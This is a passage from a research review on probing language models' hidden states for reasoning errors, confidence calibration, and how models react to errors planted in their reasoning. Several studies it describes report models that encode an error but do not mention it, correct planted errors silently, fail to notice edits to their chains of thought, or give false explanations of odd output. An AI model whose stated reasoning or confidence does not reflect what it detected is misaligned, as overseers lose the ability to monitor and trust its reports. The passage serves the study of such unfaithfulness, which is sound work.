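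Even if the hidden states contain information that no reader can find in the first step, the probe may be detecting that the problem is hard for the model rather than that the model has made an error. The first step of the solution about the cows is correct, so there is no mistake yet to detect.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt. Averaged over three mathematics datasets, their linear probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, while a word-count classifier applied to the question scored 0.64. This gap is as large as the one Yuan and colleagues found, although here the model had not started to reason. Probes for two other Qwen models scored 0.79 and 0.68.

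Bulut tested whether the start of a solution improves predictions made from the question alone. For two small models, predictions from question features such as topic and difficulty level had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens of the solution, some of them from hidden states, raised this to 0.85. The interval for the change runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test does not rule out a moderate effect.

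Results on Kirin's second set of puzzles were similar. Six facts about each puzzle, combined with the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did (0.68 for both), and combining all of these gave 0.73. On pairs of answers to the same puzzle, where difficulty can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the probe still beat chance, but a word-count classifier did as well. Much of the signal in the first step therefore probably reflects difficulty. To find out how much, Yuan and colleagues would have to compare the first steps of right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

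### Choosing among solutions to the same problem

If a probe can recognise wrong solutions, a model could write several and keep the one with the lowest error score. Yuan and colleagues tried this with up to 12 solutions per problem. The table shows the share of problems solved when the model wrote 12.

| Method of choosing | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest error score | 62% | 70% |
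| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The probe did little better than random choice and worse than taking the most common answer. It could do this poorly despite an AUROC of 0.95 because that figure comes mostly from comparing solutions to different problems. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, describe an imaginary model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A confidence score gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05.

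If there are equal numbers of each kind of answer, this score has an AUROC of 0.95 and is perfectly calibrated. But it cannot be used to choose among several answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same value.

Yuan and colleagues did compare complete solutions to the same problem, using five solutions to each of 50 problems. Qwen2.5-3B got 18 of these problems right in some attempts and wrong in others. On those, the error score averaged 0.28 for right solutions and 0.48 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. Here d is 0.55. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same variance, d converts to an AUROC:

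AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. This conversion is rough because it assumes normally distributed scores, and scores limited to between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.37 cannot be close to normal.

By the same formula, the AUROC within problems is about 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it is 0.42, because wrong solutions had lower error scores on average than right ones. That figure comes from only 14 problems, so it may be noise.

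Given one right and one wrong solution, a score with an AUROC of 0.65 picks the right one 65% of the time. This helps only on problems where the model produces both right and wrong solutions, which were 36% of the problems in the five-solution test. Picking the right solution on 65% of those problems instead of 50% would raise overall accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Compared with random choice, using the score lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 1 point with 3 solutions, but raised it by 3 points with 8 solutions and by 6 points with 12. For Qwen2.5-7B, the change was between −2 and +3 points. These results are about what a weak and noisy signal would produce.

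A weak confidence signal can still improve a vote among sampled answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues showed nine models their own answers and recorded the probability each model gave to its answer being correct. This score was higher for the right answer in only 62% of pairs from the same question, but a vote among 10 answers weighted by it was as accurate as an unweighted vote among about 19. Their best-calibrated measure, in which the model rated its answer as either 0 or 1, favoured the right answer in 52% of pairs and improved the vote least. Yuan and colleagues do not report a vote weighted by their probe.

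Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found the same difference using scores that need no probe. They measured how strongly five reasoning models favoured particular next tokens, and averaged this over each response. The averages predicted which questions a model would get right better than they predicted which of its responses to the same question were right. Information about difficulty was available early in a response, and information about correctness was more concentrated near the end. This timing also suggests that a signal in the first step more likely reflects difficulty than correctness.

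### Self-correction, steering and patching

Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should review its work. If the error score was high, they told the model to look for errors and correct them. This left accuracy unchanged, at 60% for Qwen2.5-3B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. Making the models review every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points.

They then tested perfect detection by having the models review only wrong solutions. Accuracy rose by just 1 point for each model. Qwen2.5-3B had got 40% of the problems wrong, so it repaired about one wrong solution in 40. A better probe could not have helped much, because the models corrected so few errors. The prompt also did not say where the error was.

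To steer the models, Yuan and colleagues changed the hidden state **h** along the probe's direction **ŵ**, which is the probe's list of weights scaled to length 1:

**h**′ = **h** − α(**h** · **ŵ**)**ŵ**

The product **h** · **ŵ** measures how far the hidden state extends in the error direction. If it is 3, setting α to 1 reduces it to 0, and setting α to 8 changes it to −21. Qwen2.5-3B gained at most 3 points, and at the highest setting it lost 6 while Qwen2.5-7B gained 4. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for Ouro-RLTT, and none consistently improved the model's answers, although the tests were small. Phan and colleagues had more success with a different vector, which made their models better at spotting mistakes.

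Yuan and colleagues treat activation patching as their strongest test of causality. They took hidden states from a correct solution and blended them into the model's states while it wrote a new solution to the same problem:

**h**′ = (1 − α)**h**(wrong) + α**h**(correct)

With α at 0.5, accuracy fell from 65% to 0% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 33% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the states completely did less damage, leaving accuracy at 35% and 33% respectively. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning quality depends on many layers rather than on a single feature that researchers can edit.

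A simpler explanation for the collapse is that two solutions to the same problem soon use different words, so a state from a number in one may be mixed into the middle of a sentence in the other. The later layers may be unable to use this mixture, whether or not either state contains a signal about errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoided this problem by patching between solutions that matched except for the planted error.

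Hidden states from a reasoning trace can help a model reach the right answer without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* moved single states from a trace into a run where the model answered directly. This recovered the right answer with 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Yuan and colleagues also subtracted the error direction in the patching experiment, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33% to 47%. All of this model's results are close to multiples of one fifteenth. If the test had 15 problems, the gain is only two more correct answers, too few to show whether the subtraction improves accuracy.

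### Sources of inflated confidence

When asked for their confidence as a percentage, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). Several groups have looked inside models to see how they produce these ratings, mostly using short factual questions.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its own answer to a trivia question. Without changing the text, they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the rating dropped to the lowest category. They then restored the original hidden state at one other position at a time. Restoring it at the line break after the answer brought back part of the confidence, most strongly at layer 25.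 Restoring it at the last token before the rating brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only after layer 30.

The order suggests that the model evaluates its answer right after writing it and copies the result when it gives a rating. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12, so stated confidence can be fairly informative.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that push confidence ratings up. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the models' tendency towards high ratings by subtracting the average score of number tokens such as 10 and 20 from that of tokens such as 80 and 90. They then replaced wrong answers with the right ones and selected the cases in which this tendency fell sharply, which were those where the model was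 more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

A refined version of edge attribution patching traced the difference to a small circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. Less than 0.6% of the connections reproduced over 85% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency towards high ratings. The circuit had mostly the same components in all three datasets.

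A control experiment tested whether the circuit responds to the truth of an answer. Qwen2.5-3B had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. Zhao and colleagues replaced "architect" with "politician", "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest", or the irrelevant "board game". Across many such questions, each kind of replacement lowered the tendency by between 7.7 and 8.7 points. The circuit therefore seems to raise confidence in the model's own answer, whether or not it is true.

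This result covers only part of how models rate themselves. Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the right answer lowered confidence. When they studied cases in which it raised confidence, the circuit they found shared none of the ten most important components with the first. They also did not test mathematical solutions, so the same circuit may not explain the ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected.

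Weakening the first circuit brought the confidence ratings closer to actual accuracy. On one dataset, the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.57 to 0.02. A standard statistical correction, fitted to labelled answers, reduced it to 0.01. Either method can improve calibration by lowering an overconfident model's ratings, even if the ratings get no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

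Confidence ratings may also reflect how committed a model is to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four ordinary models, the ratings usually predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. For ratings in words, the typical difference in AUROC was 0.13. The pattern also held in four reasoning models. Probabilities computed from the ordinary models' output scores did not consistently predict the decision better than correctness.

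If ratings work like this, a model can give a wrong solution a 5 without withholding an error it has detected. The process that produces the rating may not use the information that the probe finds. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found some support for this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, so their accuracy signal must again be about the question and not about a mistake in the answer.

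They then used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of a correct answer and steered the stated confidence towards that estimate, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Yuan and colleagues used their signal only to try to improve the answers, but it might work better for correcting the confidence ratings.

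## Planted errors that models encode but do not mention

The probes of Yuan and colleagues may have detected hard problems rather than wrong solutions. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by planting errors and comparing clean and corrupted versions of the same problem. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes told the two versions apart almost perfectly, but the models' replies expressed no doubt. Goel and colleagues call this knowing but not saying. The evidence that the models know is weaker than the probes' accuracy suggests, because much of the signal can be read from the digits in the prompt.

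### Five kinds of planted error

A program generated 500 problems from 12 templates on topics such as percentages, rates, geometry and compound interest. Each problem takes two to four steps, and the answers to earlier steps appear in the prompt as if the model had written them.

The 500 problems yield 1,400 traces: 500 clean ones, 500 with an error in the first step, 250 with an error in the second and 150 with an error in the third. The program recalculates the steps after an error from the wrong value, as a model would if it had made the mistake itself. It plants five kinds of error, shown here with made-up numbers:

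| Error type | Correct result | Planted result |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 4 = 49 |
| Wrong operator | 3 × 3, giving 9 | 3 + 3, giving 6 |
| Wrong unit | 90 minutes | 90 hours |
| Wrong magnitude | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 4 = 480 |
| Wrong percentage base | 30% of 200, giving 60 | 70% of 200, giving 140 |

Goel and colleagues train the probe on pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer to the first step. One prompt might contain 48 and the other 49, each followed by the same question about the second step. The main probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A third version of each problem contains the planted error and a question about how confident the model is.

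### Detection and failure prediction

Goel and colleagues tested four models, one of them in two modes, for a total of five variants. They scored each probe on detection (telling corrupted prompts from clean ones) and failure prediction (telling which corrupted prompts will make the model's final answer wrong).

| Model | Detection AUROC | Failure-prediction AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
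| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The two scores can differ this much because they compare different cases. Suppose a probe gives every clean prompt an error score below 0.1 and gives four corrupted prompts 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, so it detects the errors perfectly. If the model then fails on the prompts that scored 0.97 and 0.93 and succeeds on the other two, only two of the four pairs of a failure and a success are in the right order, and the AUROC for failure prediction is 0.5. The probe is right that all four prompts contain an error, but the model may either use the wrong value and answer incorrectly or recalculate and silently recover.

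Goel and colleagues also preregistered the hypothesis that an error would be more likely to lead to a wrong answer if the probe kept detecting it over several steps. Neither the share of steps with a high probe score nor the highest single score predicted a wrong answer in any model.

Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption and then tested the same probe on failure, so these results don't show that hidden states lack information about failure. A probe trained on failures might do better, and other groups have had some success predicting wrong final answers by training on them directly.

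The definition of failure also makes the near-chance scores hard to interpret. A trace counts as a failure only if the model answers wrongly with the planted error and correctly with the clean prompt. Clean accuracy was 23% to 31%, so for most problems the model was wrong either way. The paper's formula puts these cases in the same class as successful recoveries. A probe that perfectly separated right final answers from wrong ones would therefore do badly on this test.

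The number of failures must have been small, too. The reported percentages fit a test with 86 problems, in which case Qwen3-4B's clean accuracy of 29.1% would mean it solved 25. At most 25 corrupted traces could count as failures, and probably far fewer did, because accuracy with the planted errors was still 27.9%. With 25 failures among 86 traces, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive ability would fall between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of tests. With 10 failures, it would fall between about 0.31 and 0.69. The test could therefore easily have missed a weak ability to predict failure.

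Some recoveries may not be real either, because the paper's scoring rule accepts any answer within 1% of the true one. If an off-by-one error turned 480 into 481 and the model carried it through to the end, the final answer could still count as correct.

The low clean accuracy is surprising because the prompt already contains the first step. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.7% in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) and 79% to 82% in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Short replies are a more likely cause than problem difficulty. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 18 tokens in its ordinary mode, which leaves little room for intermediate steps. The templates may also be harder than GSM8K, although their arithmetic looks no more difficult.

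### Held-out problems and error types

In one of two checks on whether the probes had learned something general, Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003. This rules out memorisation of individual problems, but the test problems still came from the same 12 templates as the training problems, with numbers from the same fixed lists.

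The second check left out one error type at a time, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 in every case. It was 1.00 in all five variants for wrong units and wrong magnitudes, and lowest for off-by-one errors, where it ranged from 0.916 in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.992 in Llama-3.1-8B. Off-by-one errors are the most interesting case because 49 looks as plausible as 48 unless you do the multiplication. Goel and colleagues take this as their best evidence that the probes detect corruption in general rather than the signs of a particular error.

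The probes could also transfer between error types by detecting numbers that don't occur in clean prompts. Because the templates draw on fixed lists of prices, rates and percentages, correct results come from a limited set and may often be round. Adding 1 to a correct result of 60, multiplying it by 10 or using the wrong operator would tend to produce a number outside that set. The paper also pooled the clean traces across the five tests. If this means the probes were tested on clean traces they had trained on, the scores are probably too high.

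### A signal after one layer

The last-token probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 at layer 0, before any computation, in every variant. Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the model's computation, not from the token's identity. But both versions of a prompt end in the same token, so the probe would score 0.5 at layer 0 even if the signal were superficial.

By layer 1, the AUROC had risen by 0.38 to 0.41. In the first layer, attention can copy information from earlier tokens to the last one, but the states it copies from contain only the tokens' identities. Attention could pass on that the prompt contains an unusual number, but one layer is much less likely to multiply 12 by 4 and compare the product with the number in the text. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B had the right total for sums as simple as 5 + 8 only in its higher layers.

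The probes that averaged over the whole prompt provide more direct evidence of a superficial cue. For Qwen2.5-3B, such a probe had an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. Goel and colleagues explain this by saying that the average includes tokens that come after the error, when the network has already processed it. At layer 0, however, the network hasn't processed anything. Each token's state is a fixed list of numbers, **e**ᵥ for token v, so apart from the constant and the rescaling of the inputs, the probe computes

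**w** · **a** = Σᵥ (nᵥ / T)(**w** · **e**ᵥ),

where **a** is the average state, nᵥ is how often token v occurs in the prompt and T is the prompt's length. Each token contributes a fixed weight times its frequency. This is a word-count classifier, and it puts 91% of the pairs in the right order without any arithmetic.

Later layers raised this model's best AUROC to 0.99, cutting the share of misordered pairs from 9% to about 1%. That improvement may well involve some checking of the calculation. Researchers could find out by repeating the test on held-out error types at layer 0. If the average still detected off-by-one errors about as well as the best layer did, the high scores would not require the model to check anything. Holding out whole templates would also help.

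The paper has no text baseline that takes the prompt as input. It compares the probes with six measures of uncertainty, such as the average probability of the tokens in the model's reply. The best of these scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. But these measures are taken on the reply, and a model that accepts the planted 49 in the prompt can still assign high probability to the tokens that follow. The probability that the model gives to the planted number would be a fairer comparison.

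Similar doubts have arisen about probes for other purposes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that simple classifiers based on short word sequences recognised malicious prompts about as well as probes did.

### Hedging and confidence scores

In ordinary mode, each of the four models wrote 258 replies, none of which contained hedging or overconfident language. In thinking mode, Qwen3-4B hedged in 1.9% of replies. However, replies of about 18 tokens rarely have room for doubts, and a reply that simply gave the right value for the first step would not count as hedging. The lack of hedging therefore does not show that the models ignored the error.

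Goel and colleagues also asked for confidence scores from 0 to 10. They report that the scores collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and that answers at the top were wrong about as often as answers at the bottom. They conclude that stated confidence acts as a crude plausibility filter. They don't give the share of scores at the ends or the two error rates, so the strength of this result is unclear. With 86 problems and few correct answers, the study could miss even a considerable difference between the two groups. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, the ratings of Qwen2.5-3B, one of the same models, carried some information. Asking for a score also did not make the models' answers more accurate.

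### Thinking mode

Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Turning on this mode barely changed the probe's AUROC, but accuracy fell from 29.1% to 12.8% on clean prompts and from 27.9% to 1.2% on corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

More likely, the model ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. Its replies in thinking mode averaged 89.5 tokens, while Qwen, the model's developer, recommends allowing 32,768 for most questions. Qwen also warns that always choosing the most probable token in this mode can cause endless repetition. Running out of tokens would also explain why accuracy fell on clean prompts, where there was no error to notice. If the model used some of its tokens to recheck the wrong value, it would run out more often on corrupted prompts. The drop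 to 1.2% could then be a sign that the model did react to the errors, but the paper gives no way to check.

The stable AUROC adds little evidence, because the probe uses hidden states from the prompt, before the model starts to reason. Both modes use the same weights and nearly the same prompt, so these hidden states should be similar whatever the model writes afterwards.

### Three attempts at repair

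Goel and colleagues also tested whether the probe could trigger a repair while the model was working. Whenever the error score passed a threshold, up to three times per trace, they tried one of three responses:

- Reprompt: add a fixed instruction to recheck the work.
- Replace-prior: delete the previous step, have the model redo it, and continue from the new version.
- Branch-and-pick: keep the context, sample four versions of the next step, and continue from the one with the lowest error score.

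The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted traces. A rescued answer went from wrong to right, and a broken one went from right to wrong.

| Method | Rescued | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Replace-prior | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points |

On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none. Goel and colleagues favour it for this reason, although it makes the model's run take about ten times as much compute. The counts are too small to support a preference. If each change were equally likely to be a rescue or a break, five changes would split at least as unevenly as four to one 38% of the time, and four changes would all go the same way 12.5% of the time. The results by error type are even less certain. Replace-prior rescued seven answers and broke one when the unit was wrong,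 but rescued two and broke four when the percentage was wrong.

Replace-prior reduced the share of cases in which the probe's score passed the threshold from 96–100% to 32–39%. Because accuracy did not rise to match, Goel and colleagues infer that the direction the probe found is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. That may be true, but accuracy had little room to rise. They report that planted errors lowered it by 4 to 8 points, though their table shows a drop of 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B, and undoing the errors can't be expected to raise accuracy by more than it fell. On Qwen2.5-3B, replace-prior raised accuracy by 7.7 points, about as much as a complete repair would.

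These experiments also provide little evidence about the probe's value as an alarm, because every trace contained an error and the alarm nearly always went off. The probe has a substantive role only in branch-and-pick, where it chooses among four candidates. Comparing its choices with random selection would show how much it contributes.

### Asking models whether someone edited their reasoning

Models might mention more planted errors if they had room to reason and grounds for suspicion. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They used four open-weight models, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, which have 117 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters and are much larger than the models in the probing studies. They did not examine hidden states.

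The models first solved graduate-level science questions, problems from the broad MMLU-Pro exam, and AIME problems. The researchers then edited half of the reasoning traces and put every trace back as the model's own reasoning. For each edit, they inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, deleted the last half of the trace, or substituted another model's reasoning on the same problem. The model had to say whether someone had modified the trace, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

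Without a warning, the models did no better than chance at detecting edits, and they did not comment when half of the trace was missing or came from another model. When they were warned that someone might have edited their reasoning, their accuracy was usually only modestly above 50%, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the last half of the trace was deleted, most results on the science questions and MMLU-Pro were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The rainforest sentence was the easiest edit to detect.

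In another test, the models were given only the first half of a trace, sometimes edited, and had to continue it and point out anything suspicious. Accuracy was similar or lower. Detection fell below 50% when the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. Such a sentence is more like a real reasoning error than an off-topic remark about the rainforest is.

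Napa and colleagues also told the models the type of edit and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models found the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of traces, but they found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. The models were about as good at detecting edits in other models' traces as in their own, so they were probably noticing oddities in the text rather than recognising their own style of reasoning.

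Most of these edits leave the reasoning correct. A paraphrased step is still valid, and another model's solution may be better than the original, so missing such an edit is different from accepting an error. Some of the edits that models noticed did involve real errors. For example, Qwen3-235B flagged a trace that correctly concluded that a physics theory was not renormalizable but then selected the opposite answer. An informal 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues, cited by Napa and colleagues, also found that models rarely flagged edits but were more likely to notice those that affected a decision.

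How often a model reports inserted text can depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text arguing for one of two options, such as indie or blockbuster games, into the replies of Anthropic's proprietary model Claude Opus 4.5. The model's balanced accuracy at spotting the insertions was 55% to 68%, but with the researchers' most effective prompt it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong.

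### Measuring the reaction to a changed word

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) recorded how 19 open-weight models, with about 2 to 72 billion parameters, reacted to planted errors both internally and in writing. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word such as "canoe". The internal signal was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token it writes. Cetoli averaged surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement and subtracted the average for an undisturbed answer.

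Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. The share of replies that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%, and models with larger rises did not remark on it more often. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B (0.54), which remarked on the word in 13% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it most often (46%), but its surprisal rose by only 0.18. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. Models that remarked on the word usually gave a false explanation. Gemma 3 27B, for example, wrote that it had been trying to be playful.

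Higher surprisal is weak evidence that a model has detected an error, because any text is harder to continue after a nonsense word. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent or fixated on the word, which would raise surprisal by itself. The 0.1% figure also reflects a very strict standard, since a reply that apologises for a slip has noticed the odd word even if it gets the cause wrong. The share of replies that remarked on the word is more relevant to reasoning errors, and it differed widely between models that all had the same kind of internal reaction.

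## Planted errors that models correct without mentioning them

Models in Goel and colleagues' experiments gave short replies, which left them little room to react to a planted error. Phan and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace and then a separate final answer. The models were Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B). After a planted arithmetic error, the R1 models usually carried the wrong number through to the end of their reasoning, but then often gave the right final answer without mentioning the discrepancy.

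### A wrong sum followed by a right answer

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace that ended in a wrong sum, 3 + 4 = 6. Phan and colleagues placed this text at the start of R1-32B's reasoning and let the model continue:

- Reasoning: 16 − 6 = 10 eggs are left, and 10 × $2 = $20, so Janet makes $20 a day.
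- Final answer: Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, 16 − 7 = 9 are left, and 9 × $2 = $18.

The right answer is $18. The model corrected the sum but never wrote that the earlier sum or the $20 was wrong. Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability.

Every GSM8K and MATH-500 problem contained one planted error, with the same text used for all four models. On GSM8K, the reasoning stayed wrong but the final answer was right in 55% of cases for R1-8B, 77% for R1-14B and 74% for R1-32B. On MATH-500, these silent recoveries made up 41% to 58% of cases for the three R1 models. The R1 models corrected the error during their reasoning less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B did so in about 40% of GSM8K cases and 78% of MATH-500 cases, and recovered silently in 20% and 6%, respectively.

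The style of the planted text may help explain why the R1 models so rarely corrected its errors while reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models continued solutions that contained a planted error. QwQ-32B-Preview reached the right answer on 66% of GSM8K problems when it had written the opening of the solution itself, but on only 24% when another model had. Silver and colleagues suggest that whether it checks itself depends on the style of the text it is continuing. GPT-5's short, tidy sentences could have had a similar effect on the smaller R1 models. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, recovered in 87% to 89% of cases regardless of which model had written the opening.

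Ordinary models had already shown silent correction before Phan and colleagues reported what they describe as the first finding of it in reasoning models. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed one number in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and had each model continue its own solution. They read the results by hand and found that the models sometimes pointed out the error and sometimes returned to the right value without mentioning it.

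All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error led to more explicit recoveries and fewer silent ones. In the other two, it mainly led to more silent ones. GPT-4 was least likely to point out a wrong result that appeared twice in the text, but its silent recoveries depended less on where the error was. Small models approved the same kind of repeated error in the experiments of Bertolazzi and colleagues.

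Larger models usually recover from planted errors more often, whether or not they mention them. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) had 13 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continue GSM8K solutions that contained a wrong calculation. The error reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less.

### Memorised answers and ignored traces

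GSM8K is public, so the models may have memorised the answer to the question about Janet, which is 18. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, numbers and settings. In one, Carlos picks 30 oranges, keeps 6, makes juice from 8 and sells the rest for $1 each, which earns him $16. Silent recovery remained common in all four models on the rewritten problems.

The models might also ignore the reasoning trace and solve the problem again in the final answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so that the model had only the trace. In another test, they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also tried ending the reasoning right after the wrong sum, and adding "Wait" after it. The table gives the share of GSM8K cases with a silent recovery.

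| Version of the test | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Rewritten problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Answer refers to the trace | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasoning ends at the wrong sum | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| "Wait" added | 3% | 22% | 31% | 30% |

The rates with "Wait" are low because the word prompted the models to fix more errors during their reasoning, so those recoveries no longer count as silent.

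Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply ignore the trace. When the question was hidden, the models must have read the trace, because they had no other source for the numbers. But the trace about Janet repeats every fact needed to solve the problem: 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 used for baking and a price of $2. A model could take these facts, ignore the trace's results and redo the arithmetic.

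In that case, the model could correct 3 + 4 = 6 without detecting that it is wrong. It writes its final answers step by step, so it would add 3 and 4 again and get 7. R1-32B also wrote out 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer when nobody had planted an error, so repeating the sum was not a reaction to the mistake, at least in this example. The high rates when the reasoning ends at the wrong sum also fit this explanation, since the model then has fewer wrong results to copy.

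### Recovery from natural errors

The models almost never recovered silently from their own mistakes. Without planted errors, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer in 1.9% of R1-8B's GSM8K cases and in less than 1% of cases for every other combination of model and dataset. Phan and colleagues infer that the models do not use their critique ability unless someone plants an error.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they include all the problems on which the reasoning was right, where there was no error to recover from. R1-8B's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and the model gave the right answer to about 11% of those. The comparable figure for planted errors is still much higher, at least 55%.

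The same difference would appear if the model redid the sums in its final answer. R1-8B normally solves about 84% of GSM8K problems, so a second attempt will usually succeed after a planted error. Its natural errors occur on problems that are hard for it, where a second attempt is more likely to fail too. Silver and colleagues warn that planted errors may also be unusually easy to correct because these models would hardly ever make an error such as 3 + 4 = 6.

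In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues found a similar contrast for explicit corrections. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions with a planted error followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. On small Sudoku puzzles, the trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by a version of the model without this training. For Gemma 3 on four-digit multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%.

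The natural errors in multiplication were of a familiar kind. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, they reproduced at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. They attribute the drop on natural errors to context, since these occur at points where the model is prone to them, while the planted errors were at random positions. The trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. When it recognised an error but failed to fix it, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. High recovery rates from planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how often models will catch their own errors.

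### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for the source of the silent recoveries in the models' hidden states. For 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they compared a normal run with a run that contained a planted error and wrong reasoning. Both runs ended in the right answer. For each run, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer. The critique vector at layer ℓ is the average difference between the two:

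**v**ₗ = (1/N) Σ_q [**h**ₗ(planted, q) − **h**ₗ(normal, q)]

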